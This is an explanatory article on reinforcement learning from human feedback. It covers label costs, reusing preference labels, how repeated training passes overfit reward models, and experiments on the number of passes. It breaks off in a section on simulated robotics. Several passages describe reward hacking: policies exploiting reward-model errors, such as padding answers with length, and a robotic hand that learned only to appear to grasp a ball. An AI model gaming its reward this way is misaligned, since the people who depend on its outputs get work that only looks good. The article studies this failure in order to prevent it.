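# Reusing scarce human feedback and the risk of overfitting the reward signal

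## How human comparisons become a reward signal and where they are reused

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these judgments, train a second network to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The method suits tasks such as writing an engaging story, where nobody has a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two they prefer.

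Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers reuse them. They may train a reward model on the same comparison several times, use that reward model to score millions of new answers, and keep the comparison for training later models. This reuse might damage the reward signal. The reward model could learn quirks of one particular set of judgments, and the language model could learn to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

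### From comparisons to a trained policy

The basic unit is the label, one human judgment that one of two outputs is better than the other. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a typical interface in which the labeler holds a conversation with the model, sees two candidate replies and chooses one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The chosen reply may still be poor, since the labeler only has to judge it better than the other one.

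A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a network that takes a request and an output and returns a single score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the standard construction: take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in its place a linear layer with one number as its output. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

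P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the logistic loss, which for each label is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

The loss on a label is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen output one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

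Developers then optimize the policy, meaning the system in training, described by the probabilities with which it chooses its outputs. Its starting point is the reference policy. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from that starting point:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here x is a request, y is an output that the policy produces for it, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. To calculate the divergence, each output's probability under the policy is divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs the policy produces, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and one nat when every output the policy produces is about 2.7 times as likely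 as it was under the reference.

The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out before turning to their own results:

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The exponential can turn a small error in the reward model into a large error in the policy. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one output half a point too high, the ideal policy makes that output e^5, or about 148, times as likely relative to other outputs as it should be.

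There is also a way to optimize against a reward model without changing any weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is only about 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long used as an equality, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the reference policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as with long passages of text. But it can also be far too high. If the reference policy has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the model can never move more than 0.69 nats from it, however large n is.

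KL divergence, measured in nats, is useful for tracking a single optimization method but misleading for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### What a label costs

The price of a single comparison varies by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to curate preference data, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 for ordinary crowdworker labels, a rough figure because it is based on the labor cost of one 2022 project.

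Expert labels cost much more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal work from practising lawyers, who took a median of 1.92 minutes over each. It valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they were recruited, or about $4 or $32 a comparison. These values are imputed, since many of the lawyers worked pro bono. Longer or harder material takes longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds (about 7 minutes) to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

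On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. At that rate, a seven-minute expert comparison costs about $10.50 before the vendor's margin. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering some attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models.

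Even a lab with enough money has to wait for human labels. Lambert describes vendors with more demand than they can staff, who book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. A small contract, at around $500,000, might deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Models differ in how they write, and labels are most useful when they compare outputs from the model in training or a close relative, so a lab cannot stockpile the most useful labels before one of those models exists.

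*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest recent public datasets of human comparisons, with 40,476 samples. The chipmaker NVIDIA drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to build it. At least three people judged each pair, so the dataset is based on more than 120,000 judgments. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience as software engineers for the coding questions.

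A language model can supply labels instead, and this now seems to be better value for everyday tasks. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic pair costs one or two cents, about 130 times less than a human one for helpfulness data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic labels did as well as or better than human labels. On helpfulness, human labels overtook them only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models tested. On summarization, human labels never overtook them. One weakness in this evidence is that another language model judged which outputs were better. The team compared its judgments with those of two team members on 50 comparisons per task and found that it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

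Human labels remain valuable mainly where the judgment is hard. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists to label data even though they have the strongest models. Expert labels are rare even in large collections. In the data that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* draws on, only about 5.5% of the comparisons from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, count as "expert".

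### Four ways to use a label again

Teams can get more training data from each comparison by asking annotators for more detail. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight the passages they liked and disliked as well as choose a winner, which took 9% more time and produced about ten training pairs instead of one. Reusing an existing label takes even less annotator time, and a pipeline can do this in four largely unrelated places.

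An invented example shows how far apart they are. A team buys 20,000 labels at $1.30 each, for $26,000. It sets 2,000 aside for testing and fits its reward model to the other 18,000 in two full passes, or epochs. To choose settings, it fits 40 versions of the reward model and keeps the one that predicts the 2,000 test labels most accurately. It then trains the policy for 9,000 updates, using the chosen reward model to score 1,000 outputs at each update. Later it runs three more rounds, each time buying new labels and fitting a new reward model to all the labels collected so far.

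| Kind of reuse | Count in the example | Uses per label | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes over the labels | 2 passes | 2 | The reward model memorizes noise |
| Carrying labels into later rounds | 4 reward models, 2 passes each | 8 for a first-round label | Old labels describe outputs the policy no longer produces |
| Choosing between models on held-out labels | 40 versions tested | 40 per test label | The winner looks better than it is |
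| Scoring new outputs | 9,000,000 scores from 18,000 labels | 500 | The policy finds the reward model's errors |

This team "uses" each label 2 times if we count training passes, or 500 times if we count reward model scores per label. Both counts are fair, but they measure different things. During a pass, the training algorithm reads the label and changes the reward model's weights. Scoring uses no labels and leaves the weights fixed, so the nine-millionth score is exactly as accurate, for a given output, as it would have been at the start. The policy does change, moving towards outputs that score well.

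The count of 500 is therefore a poor gauge of risk. The team could score nine million outputs from the untouched reference policy and do no harm if it never used the scores. The harm comes from selecting on the scores, and KL divergence, though imperfect, tracks that better than the number of scores does. Deep reinforcement learning has its own reuse ratio, the replay ratio, which is the number of gradient updates per new step of experience. It is more like the count of passes than the count of scores.

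Testing many models on the same held-out labels can inflate the best score even if none of the models were trained on those labels. With 2,000 test labels and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. If a team tested 40 equally good versions whose errors were independent, the best would still score around 72.2%. Real versions share most of their training and make similar mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller. But the team might be looking for a real improvement of only two points.

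### Overfitting and exploitation

"Overfitting the reward" can refer to two different failures, either of which can occur without the other. The reward model overfits in the strict sense when it fits the particular labels it was trained on, noise included, and loses accuracy on new labels from the same source. The policy exploits the reward model when it raises its score by taking advantage of the reward model's errors.

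A policy can exploit a reward model even when the reward model has not overfitted. For example, a reward model might be trained on answers of 100 to 400 words, where the longer answer was usually the better one, and so learn to score length. It would predict held-out labels well, because they come from the same range. But since longer answers score higher, optimization would push the policy to write 1,500 words or more, a range in which labelers never compared answers. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an illustration, and add that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

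Length can sway even careful labelers. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which they had reversed which output was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the above-chance preference the lawyers had originally shown for the better-prepared work. Some of that effect may be legitimate, since thorough legal memos tend to be long, but a reward model fitted to such labels cannot distinguish thoroughness from mere length.

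Suppose a reward model has memorized its labels, so it ranks every training pair correctly but only 58% of new pairs. The team uses it only to choose the better of two drafts, which is best-of-n with n = 2 and a divergence of at most 0.19 nats. It picks the better draft 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the labeling budget has been wasted, but users get slightly better answers than before, without serious harm. Using the same reward model in a long reinforcement learning run would be riskier, because heavy optimization gives the policy many more chances to find the reward model's errors and pushes it much harder toward outputs that those errors overrate.

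Sources disagree about how overfitting relates to overoptimization. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* treats them as separate. In overfitting, accuracy on the training data keeps improving while the model fails to generalize, whereas overoptimization means optimizing too hard against an external signal. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their account, the measure is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance beyond it. Both views are defensible because a pipeline contains two optimizations, one stacked on the other. The two failures also require different checks. Held-out labels can reveal that a reward model has memorized its data, but they are little help in judging its scores on outputs unlike any that people have labeled.

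Lambert describes a test from early work at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score on that model no longer came with gains on the other. The gap between the scores reveals overfitting to errors specific to one half of the labels. If labelers in both halves shared a bias toward long answers, both scores would rise together and the test would miss it.

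### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring exploitation directly means repeatedly asking people during training whether the outputs are still improving. Estimating a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. A study that measured ten training runs 20 times each would need 500,000 comparisons, which would cost $650,000 at $1.30 per label.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with a method that much later work has adopted. They used a large reward model in place of people. Its score, the gold reward, defines what is truly wanted, while the policy is trained on a different score, the proxy reward. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team held back 10% for testing. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion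 parameters, to the rest. They then optimized policies against these models and measured the gold reward at every stage, which required only computation. Their plots showed the gold reward rising at first, then falling while the proxy reward kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization.

Large language models often replace human labelers, even in research meant to save human effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of which pairs of answers are most worth labeling, used one as its labeler to keep costs down.

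The method doesn't capture the gap between a label and what the labeler wanted. People sometimes choose an output that only appears to meet their aim. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. This can't happen with a gold reward model, because its score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate with one another. Their gold and proxy models all came from the same GPT-3 family, and where both miss the same flaw, the proxy will look safer than it would if people were judging.

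The experiment's most important omission for repeated passes is label noise. Its gold model always marked the higher-scoring output as the winner, so its labels had none of the mistakes and inconsistencies common in human labels. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with the majority of their peers in 66.2% of cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses are not preferences at all, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model that memorizes such labels also memorizes many errors. Experiments with noise-free gold labels therefore probably understate the effect of extra passes on a reward model trained on human labels.

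## Why repeated training on the same labels distorts a reward model

A label records which output won but not by how much, so a narrow win and a decisive one look the same in the data. The logistic loss on a label also never reaches zero, so each additional pass lowers it a little more by widening the gap between the two scores, even if the reward model already predicts the winner confidently. After enough passes, the reward model assigns near certainty to one person's judgment.

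### One comparison, trained again and again

Take a pair of outputs that only one person has compared, and let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the gap widens at the rate

dΔ/dt = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Here t is the total amount of training on the label, so every pass adds the same amount to it. If the gap starts at zero, the solution is

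Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

The fitted gap is about 0.44 at t = 1, 2.2 at t = 10 and 4.6 at t = 100. It grows more and more slowly, roughly as the logarithm of t, but never stops growing. Suppose the true gap is 1, so people choose the better output 73% of the time. The fitted gap reaches 1 at t = e, or about 2.7, and every later pass moves it further above the true gap.

That assumes the label was right. The labeler had a 27% chance of picking the worse output, in which case the same equation drives the scores apart in the wrong direction. By t = 100, the reward model then assigns a 99% probability to a result that occurs 27% of the time. The table shows the expected loss on new labels for the same pair.

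| Training t | Fitted gap | Test loss if the label is right | Test loss if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 1.24 | 3.35 | 1.81 |

Even when the label is correct, the test loss returns to its starting value by t = 10. Since nobody knows whether the label is correct, the average loss over correct and incorrect labels matters more. It is lowest just before t = 1, at a gap of 0.43. This gap corresponds to a probability of 61%, which is also the chance that a second labeler would agree with the first.

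Labels from more people for the same pair would stop the growth. If 73 of 100 people prefer one output, the 27 dissenting labels limit the reward gap, which settles at about 1 however long training lasts. Training 100 times on one person's label includes no dissenting labels, so the gap keeps growing.

In a real reward model, all pairs share the same weights, so labels on other pairs can limit the reward gap on any one pair. A large enough network removes that limit. If only the final layer is being trained, fitting a reward model is logistic regression on the difference between two outputs' features. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training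 steps. Such a setting almost always exists when there are more independent features than labels, even if many labels are wrong. For that case, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that the expected loss on new data eventually grows without limit.

### Rare comparisons and the three-armed bandit

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) traced the problem to uneven coverage. Their example is a multi-armed bandit, a choice among a few options called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

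The thousand comparisons determine the gap between arms 1 and 2 to within about 0.07. Arm 3 wins its single comparison with arm 1 with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If it wins, minimizing the training loss pushes arm 3's score infinitely far above arm 1's. A policy trained on these scores moves to arm 3 and earns nothing, even though about 730 labels in the dataset correctly favor arm 1.

The general theorem shows that for any fixed number of labels n above 500, there is a three-armed bandit in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted model's expected test loss exceeds the true model's by more than any chosen amount. In the proof, each label has a 1/n chance of comparing arms 1 and 3. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that it favors the worse arm is at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

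The result depends on training to full convergence, scores that can grow without limit, and a comparison that stays rare as the dataset grows. If the comparison rates stay fixed instead, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as labels accumulate. Capping the scores would also limit the loss.

Taken literally, the three-armed example can't explain why test loss rises after a pass or two, because the rare pair makes up only 1/n of the test data. With n = 1,000, raising the average loss by 0.1 would take a wrong gap of about 138 points, and a gap that grows like the logarithm of training time won't reach that size in practice. The example is more convincing as a small version of a dataset with thousands of rare comparisons. Language model data is like this, since most pairs of long answers appear only once. Zhu and colleagues note that with more arms, the probability of an arbitrarily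 large loss approaches 1. The policy can also be damaged without an enormous gap, because arm 3 only has to score higher than arm 1.

### When the loss rises but the ranking holds

Test loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while ranking accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly, with a gap of one point on every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every gap, the model still ranks 70% correctly, but its loss rises to 0.95, worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring all outputs equally. Its calibration is also worse, because it now assigns a 95% probability to predictions that are correct 70% of the time.

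Soudry and colleagues found that an image classifier's loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

That advice is riskier with noisy labels. Wu and colleagues proved that, for one broad class of noisy problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many labels to come close to the best achievable error rate, while gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many. In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 labels, the loss and the error rate worsened once the model had fitted all its training data. Memorizing human mistakes can therefore damage the ranking as well as the probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that better-calibrated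 reward models were usually more accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether they can pick the best of four answers, but the correlation was imperfect.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selected output unchanged. Tripling every gap between scores therefore does no harm here, and recalibrating the scores afterwards can't fix a bad ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further and argues that a reward model doesn't need to predict comparison probabilities accurately, as long as it orders outputs reliably.

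Reinforcement learning is more sensitive, because the ideal policy depends exponentially on the scores. With β = 1, a true gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better output over the worse one by 2.7, whereas the gap of 4.57 from the table multiplies them by 96. Raising β or rescaling the scores can undo this only if training has stretched every gap by the same factor, and repeated passes stretch gaps unevenly. A gap based on hundreds of labels, some of them dissenting, stays near its true value, while a gap based on a single label keeps growing, so no single value of β corrects both.

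*InfAlign* (2024) partly fixes this by replacing each score with the output's rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The ranks run from 0 to 1 for every prompt, so stretched scores no longer matter, but any mistakes in how the reward model orders the answers remain.

Wide gaps between scores are not harmful in themselves. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, make slow progress when likely outputs receive nearly equal scores. They also compressed a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate signal improved more slowly than policies trained on proxy models, even though the best proxy ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. All the reward models had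 been normalized to a common scale, so the proxies' advantage didn't come from simply scaling up the scores.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

Even a single pass through a dataset can include repeated data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine outputs, which makes labeling much faster.

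Those 36 pairs are not independent, because the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine outputs, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. If a labeler misreads the worst answer and ranks it first, that one mistake makes all eight pairs containing it wrong.

OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of the K outputs for a prompt appeared in K − 1 pairs, so a single pass could use the same output in as many as eight separate updates, much like training on it for eight passes.

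They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaging their losses. The reward model scores each output once, and the pairs produce one combined update. An output ranked fifth of nine has four wins and four losses, which cancel out if all the scores start equal. In a shuffled dataset, the same wins and losses would push its score up and down at different times. The change greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out data, and reduced computation. A single batch could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that averaging also prevents prompts with many outputs from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as one with four.

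Later teams have had the same problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. When the training set included pairs whose result could be inferred from other pairs, training accuracy approached 90% but test accuracy fell below 60%, so the team excluded those pairs. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, kept each prompt's responses in one batch when they fit. When they didn't, it moved the excess to later batches and gave up some comparisons so that no response appeared twice.

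High training accuracy can be a sign of overfitting. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At that rate, even a reward model that always predicted the majority view could match at most about 84% of individual labels. Training accuracy well above that would mean the model had memorized noise.

### Limiting the fit

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Zhu and colleagues showed why it works in the bandit. After one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two arms' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Arm 1 has net wins of about 461, and arm 3, after its one lucky win, has 1. Arm 1 stays ahead because an arm with few comparisons can't move far from its starting score. But one step also underrates good options that few people have compared. For example, an arm that won all 10 of its comparisons would rank below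 one that won 600 of 1,000.

It is hard to know when to stop training. The stopping rule in Wu and colleagues' proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so teams rely on held-out labels. Loss on those labels often starts to worsen before accuracy does, so the choice of measure affects when training stops. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, stopped when held-out accuracy no longer improved, usually after one or two passes. A single stopping time also applies to every pair in the dataset, although a pair with a hundred labels can safely take far more training than a pair with one.

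Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the single-comparison example, a penalty of 0.05Δ² would keep the gap at about 1.6 no matter how many passes followed. Wu and colleagues found that weight decay has much the same effect as early stopping. For smooth convex problems, with the penalty strength matched to the stopping time, the weights from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a full reward model. Cheems penalized extreme scores instead of large weights, by adding a term that favors scores with a bell-shaped distribution.

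A soft label sets the target probability that the preferred answer wins below 1. A hard label sets it to 1, which no finite gap between the two answers' scores can reach. With a target of 0.9, training stops widening the gap at 2.2, and with 0.73 it stops at 1. Teams can set the target from several people's votes, but that requires more labels. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's project on answering questions with a web browser, recorded how strongly labelers preferred one answer. It used 50% targets for ties but converted every other judgment to a hard label, discarding the strength of the preference.

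Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed, produces soft labels without asking anyone for more judgments. Each label starts at 1 or 0. After each pass, the algorithm updates the reward model's weights as usual and then updates the labels:

new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · predicted probability

The predicted probability comes from the reward model, and γ sets how quickly labels move toward that probability. The language model experiments used γ = 0.7, so a label of 1 becomes 0.72 if the model predicts 0.6. If the model predicts 0.3, the label becomes 0.51, which is close to a tie, and later passes hardly push the scores apart.

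The method works because a pair's scores move faster the more often it appears in the data, while every label softens at the same rate. The scores for a common pair approach their true values before its labels have changed much, but the label for a rare pair drifts toward 0.5 before its scores have moved far. In the three-armed bandit, arm 3's lucky win therefore has little effect on its score.

Zhu and colleagues first tested Iterative Data Smoothing on simulated bandits with 10 and 20 arms and 60 comparisons. In a single random run, the test loss kept falling under their method but rose under ordinary training. They then relabeled a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They drew winners at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy, unlike Gao and colleagues' gold labels. Proxy reward models with 125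 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes of ordinary training, but their test loss kept falling under Iterative Data Smoothing.

The team then trained policies against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss, so ordinary training already benefited from early stopping. Even so, the gold reward began to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models, while it kept rising with the smoothed ones. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, ordinary training reduced test accuracy only slightly, yet the policies still differed substantially in gold reward. This is some evidence that gaps of the wrong size can harm reinforcement learning even when the ranking is nearly intact.

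The method has a serious theoretical weakness. If it runs indefinitely, it can settle only where every output has the same score and every label is 0.5. The guarantee of accurate scores for common pairs holds only after the scores have converged and while the labels have barely moved. The language model experiments used γ = 0.7, which moves labels most of the way to the model's predictions in one pass, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Zhu and colleagues also devised a variant that can settle at the true scores, but in preliminary tests it performed worse and overfitted.

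The team had to choose both step sizes carefully and found that restoring the best checkpoint after each pass helped, because a bad set of updated labels could damage the model. Restoring checkpoints may explain part of the steady fall in loss. The policies were also small, at 125 million parameters.

Smoothing can erase good information along with bad. In the three-armed bandit, the lone comparison is correct 73% of the time, but the algorithm weakens it whether or not it is correct. The method also cannot correct a bias that most labelers share. If they favor long answers, the reward model will predict that long answers win, and the updates will weaken the few labels that favor shorter ones.

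## What experiments found about the number of passes

Teams usually train a reward model for a single pass over its labels to avoid overfitting. Experiments only partly support this practice. At one company, a second pass ruined the reward model. But in a controlled test with noise-free labels, four passes did as well as one, and in simulated robotics, 5,000 passes mostly did better than 300. These studies used different learning rates, batch sizes and kinds of labels, so one pass meant a different amount of training in each.

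### Four passes over 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. To test whether such small datasets gave the network too few updates, they trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000.

| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
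| 1 pass over 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 4 passes over 2,000 comparisons | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 1 pass over 8,000 comparisons | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Chance level is a loss of 0.693. The three extra passes lowered the loss by about 0.002, or 7% of the improvement from 6,000 new comparisons. When the team optimized against these models, four passes gave the same gold reward as one, while the larger dataset gave a substantially higher reward.

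So extra passes could not replace new labels, but the result is weaker evidence that extra passes are safe. These reward models had learned almost nothing after one pass, so there was little learning for three more passes to damage. The gold model's labels also contained no mistakes to memorize. The comparison averages over reward models of different sizes, which could hide harm to some of them.

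### A collapse on the second pass

By contrast, *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, says that the company's reward models memorized heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere responded by splitting training into two stages with different data. The first stage ran once through about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 better pairs, with a batch size of 16 instead of 1,024 and a peak learning rate about 13 times lower. The targets were soft labels, some based on the strength of people's preferences. Ties had a target of 0.5, and even the most trusted labels had 0.999.

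Cohere's section on reward models doesn't give the size of the collapse, the measure that revealed it or the learning rate at which it happened. It's therefore unclear whether a second pass at a lower learning rate would have been harmless.

### Passes and learning rates on RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the number of passes, the learning rate, the starting model and the data. Most of the early runs started from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. One dataset, the Tulu mix, held 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The other, the Skywork mix, held 80,000 drawn from existing preference datasets. The table gives average scores on the benchmark, where random guessing scores about 25.

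| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu model, Tulu mix | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu model, Skywork mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two runs with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a difference of a point could easily be due to chance. The larger differences depend on the learning rate. On the Tulu mix, a second pass raised the score by about three points at the two lower rates and lowered it by almost three at the highest. A third pass never helped much, and the team dropped it from later runs.

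If we plot the score against the learning rate (in millionths) times the number of passes, the nine runs in the first three rows fall on a single curve. The score rises from 57.2 at a product of 1 to 63.5 at 6, then falls steadily to 49.8 at 60. Three passes at the lowest rate and one pass at the middle rate both have a product of 3, and both scored 60.0. This roughly matches the single-comparison calculation in the previous section, where only the total amount of training matters. But we noticed the pattern after the fact, in nine runs, and a high learning rate can damage a pretrained network even when no data repeats. The single pass at the highest rate scored eight points below the best run, so even a single pass can train a model too hard.

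Malik and colleagues also point out that eight of their eighteen best reward models, the top one for each combination of starting model and data, were trained for two passes. If the team had tried one and two passes equally often and the choice made no difference, about nine of the eighteen would have had two. The count is good evidence that reward models don't generally collapse on the second pass, but not that a second pass usually helps.

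They then used all of the reward models for best-of-16 sampling and 17 of them to train policies by reinforcement learning. Four pairs differ only in the number of passes.

| Reward model | Passes | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu mix, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |
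| Both mixes, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| Skywork mix, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |

The last two columns are average scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. Best-of-16 results moved in the same direction as the benchmark score in every pair. Reinforcement learning results fell in every pair, even in the two where the reward model had become more accurate. Most of these drops are tiny, and four drops out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen. All eight policies still beat the starting policy, which scored 54.1. The team's conclusion that extra passes don't inherently hurt the policy is fair.

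The comparison shows that a reward model trained for two or three passes can still train a good policy, but it gives little evidence about how soon policy training must stop. For each reward model, the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, so a policy that improved for a while and then began to exploit its reward model would look as good as one that kept improving.

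### Thousands of passes in simulated robotics

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for eight tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as closing a box and pulling a lever. For each task, a script produced 500 labels by comparing the true rewards of two short clips of movement, so the labels had no noise. Each reward model was a small network with three hidden layers of 128 units, and the team averaged the scores of three such models.

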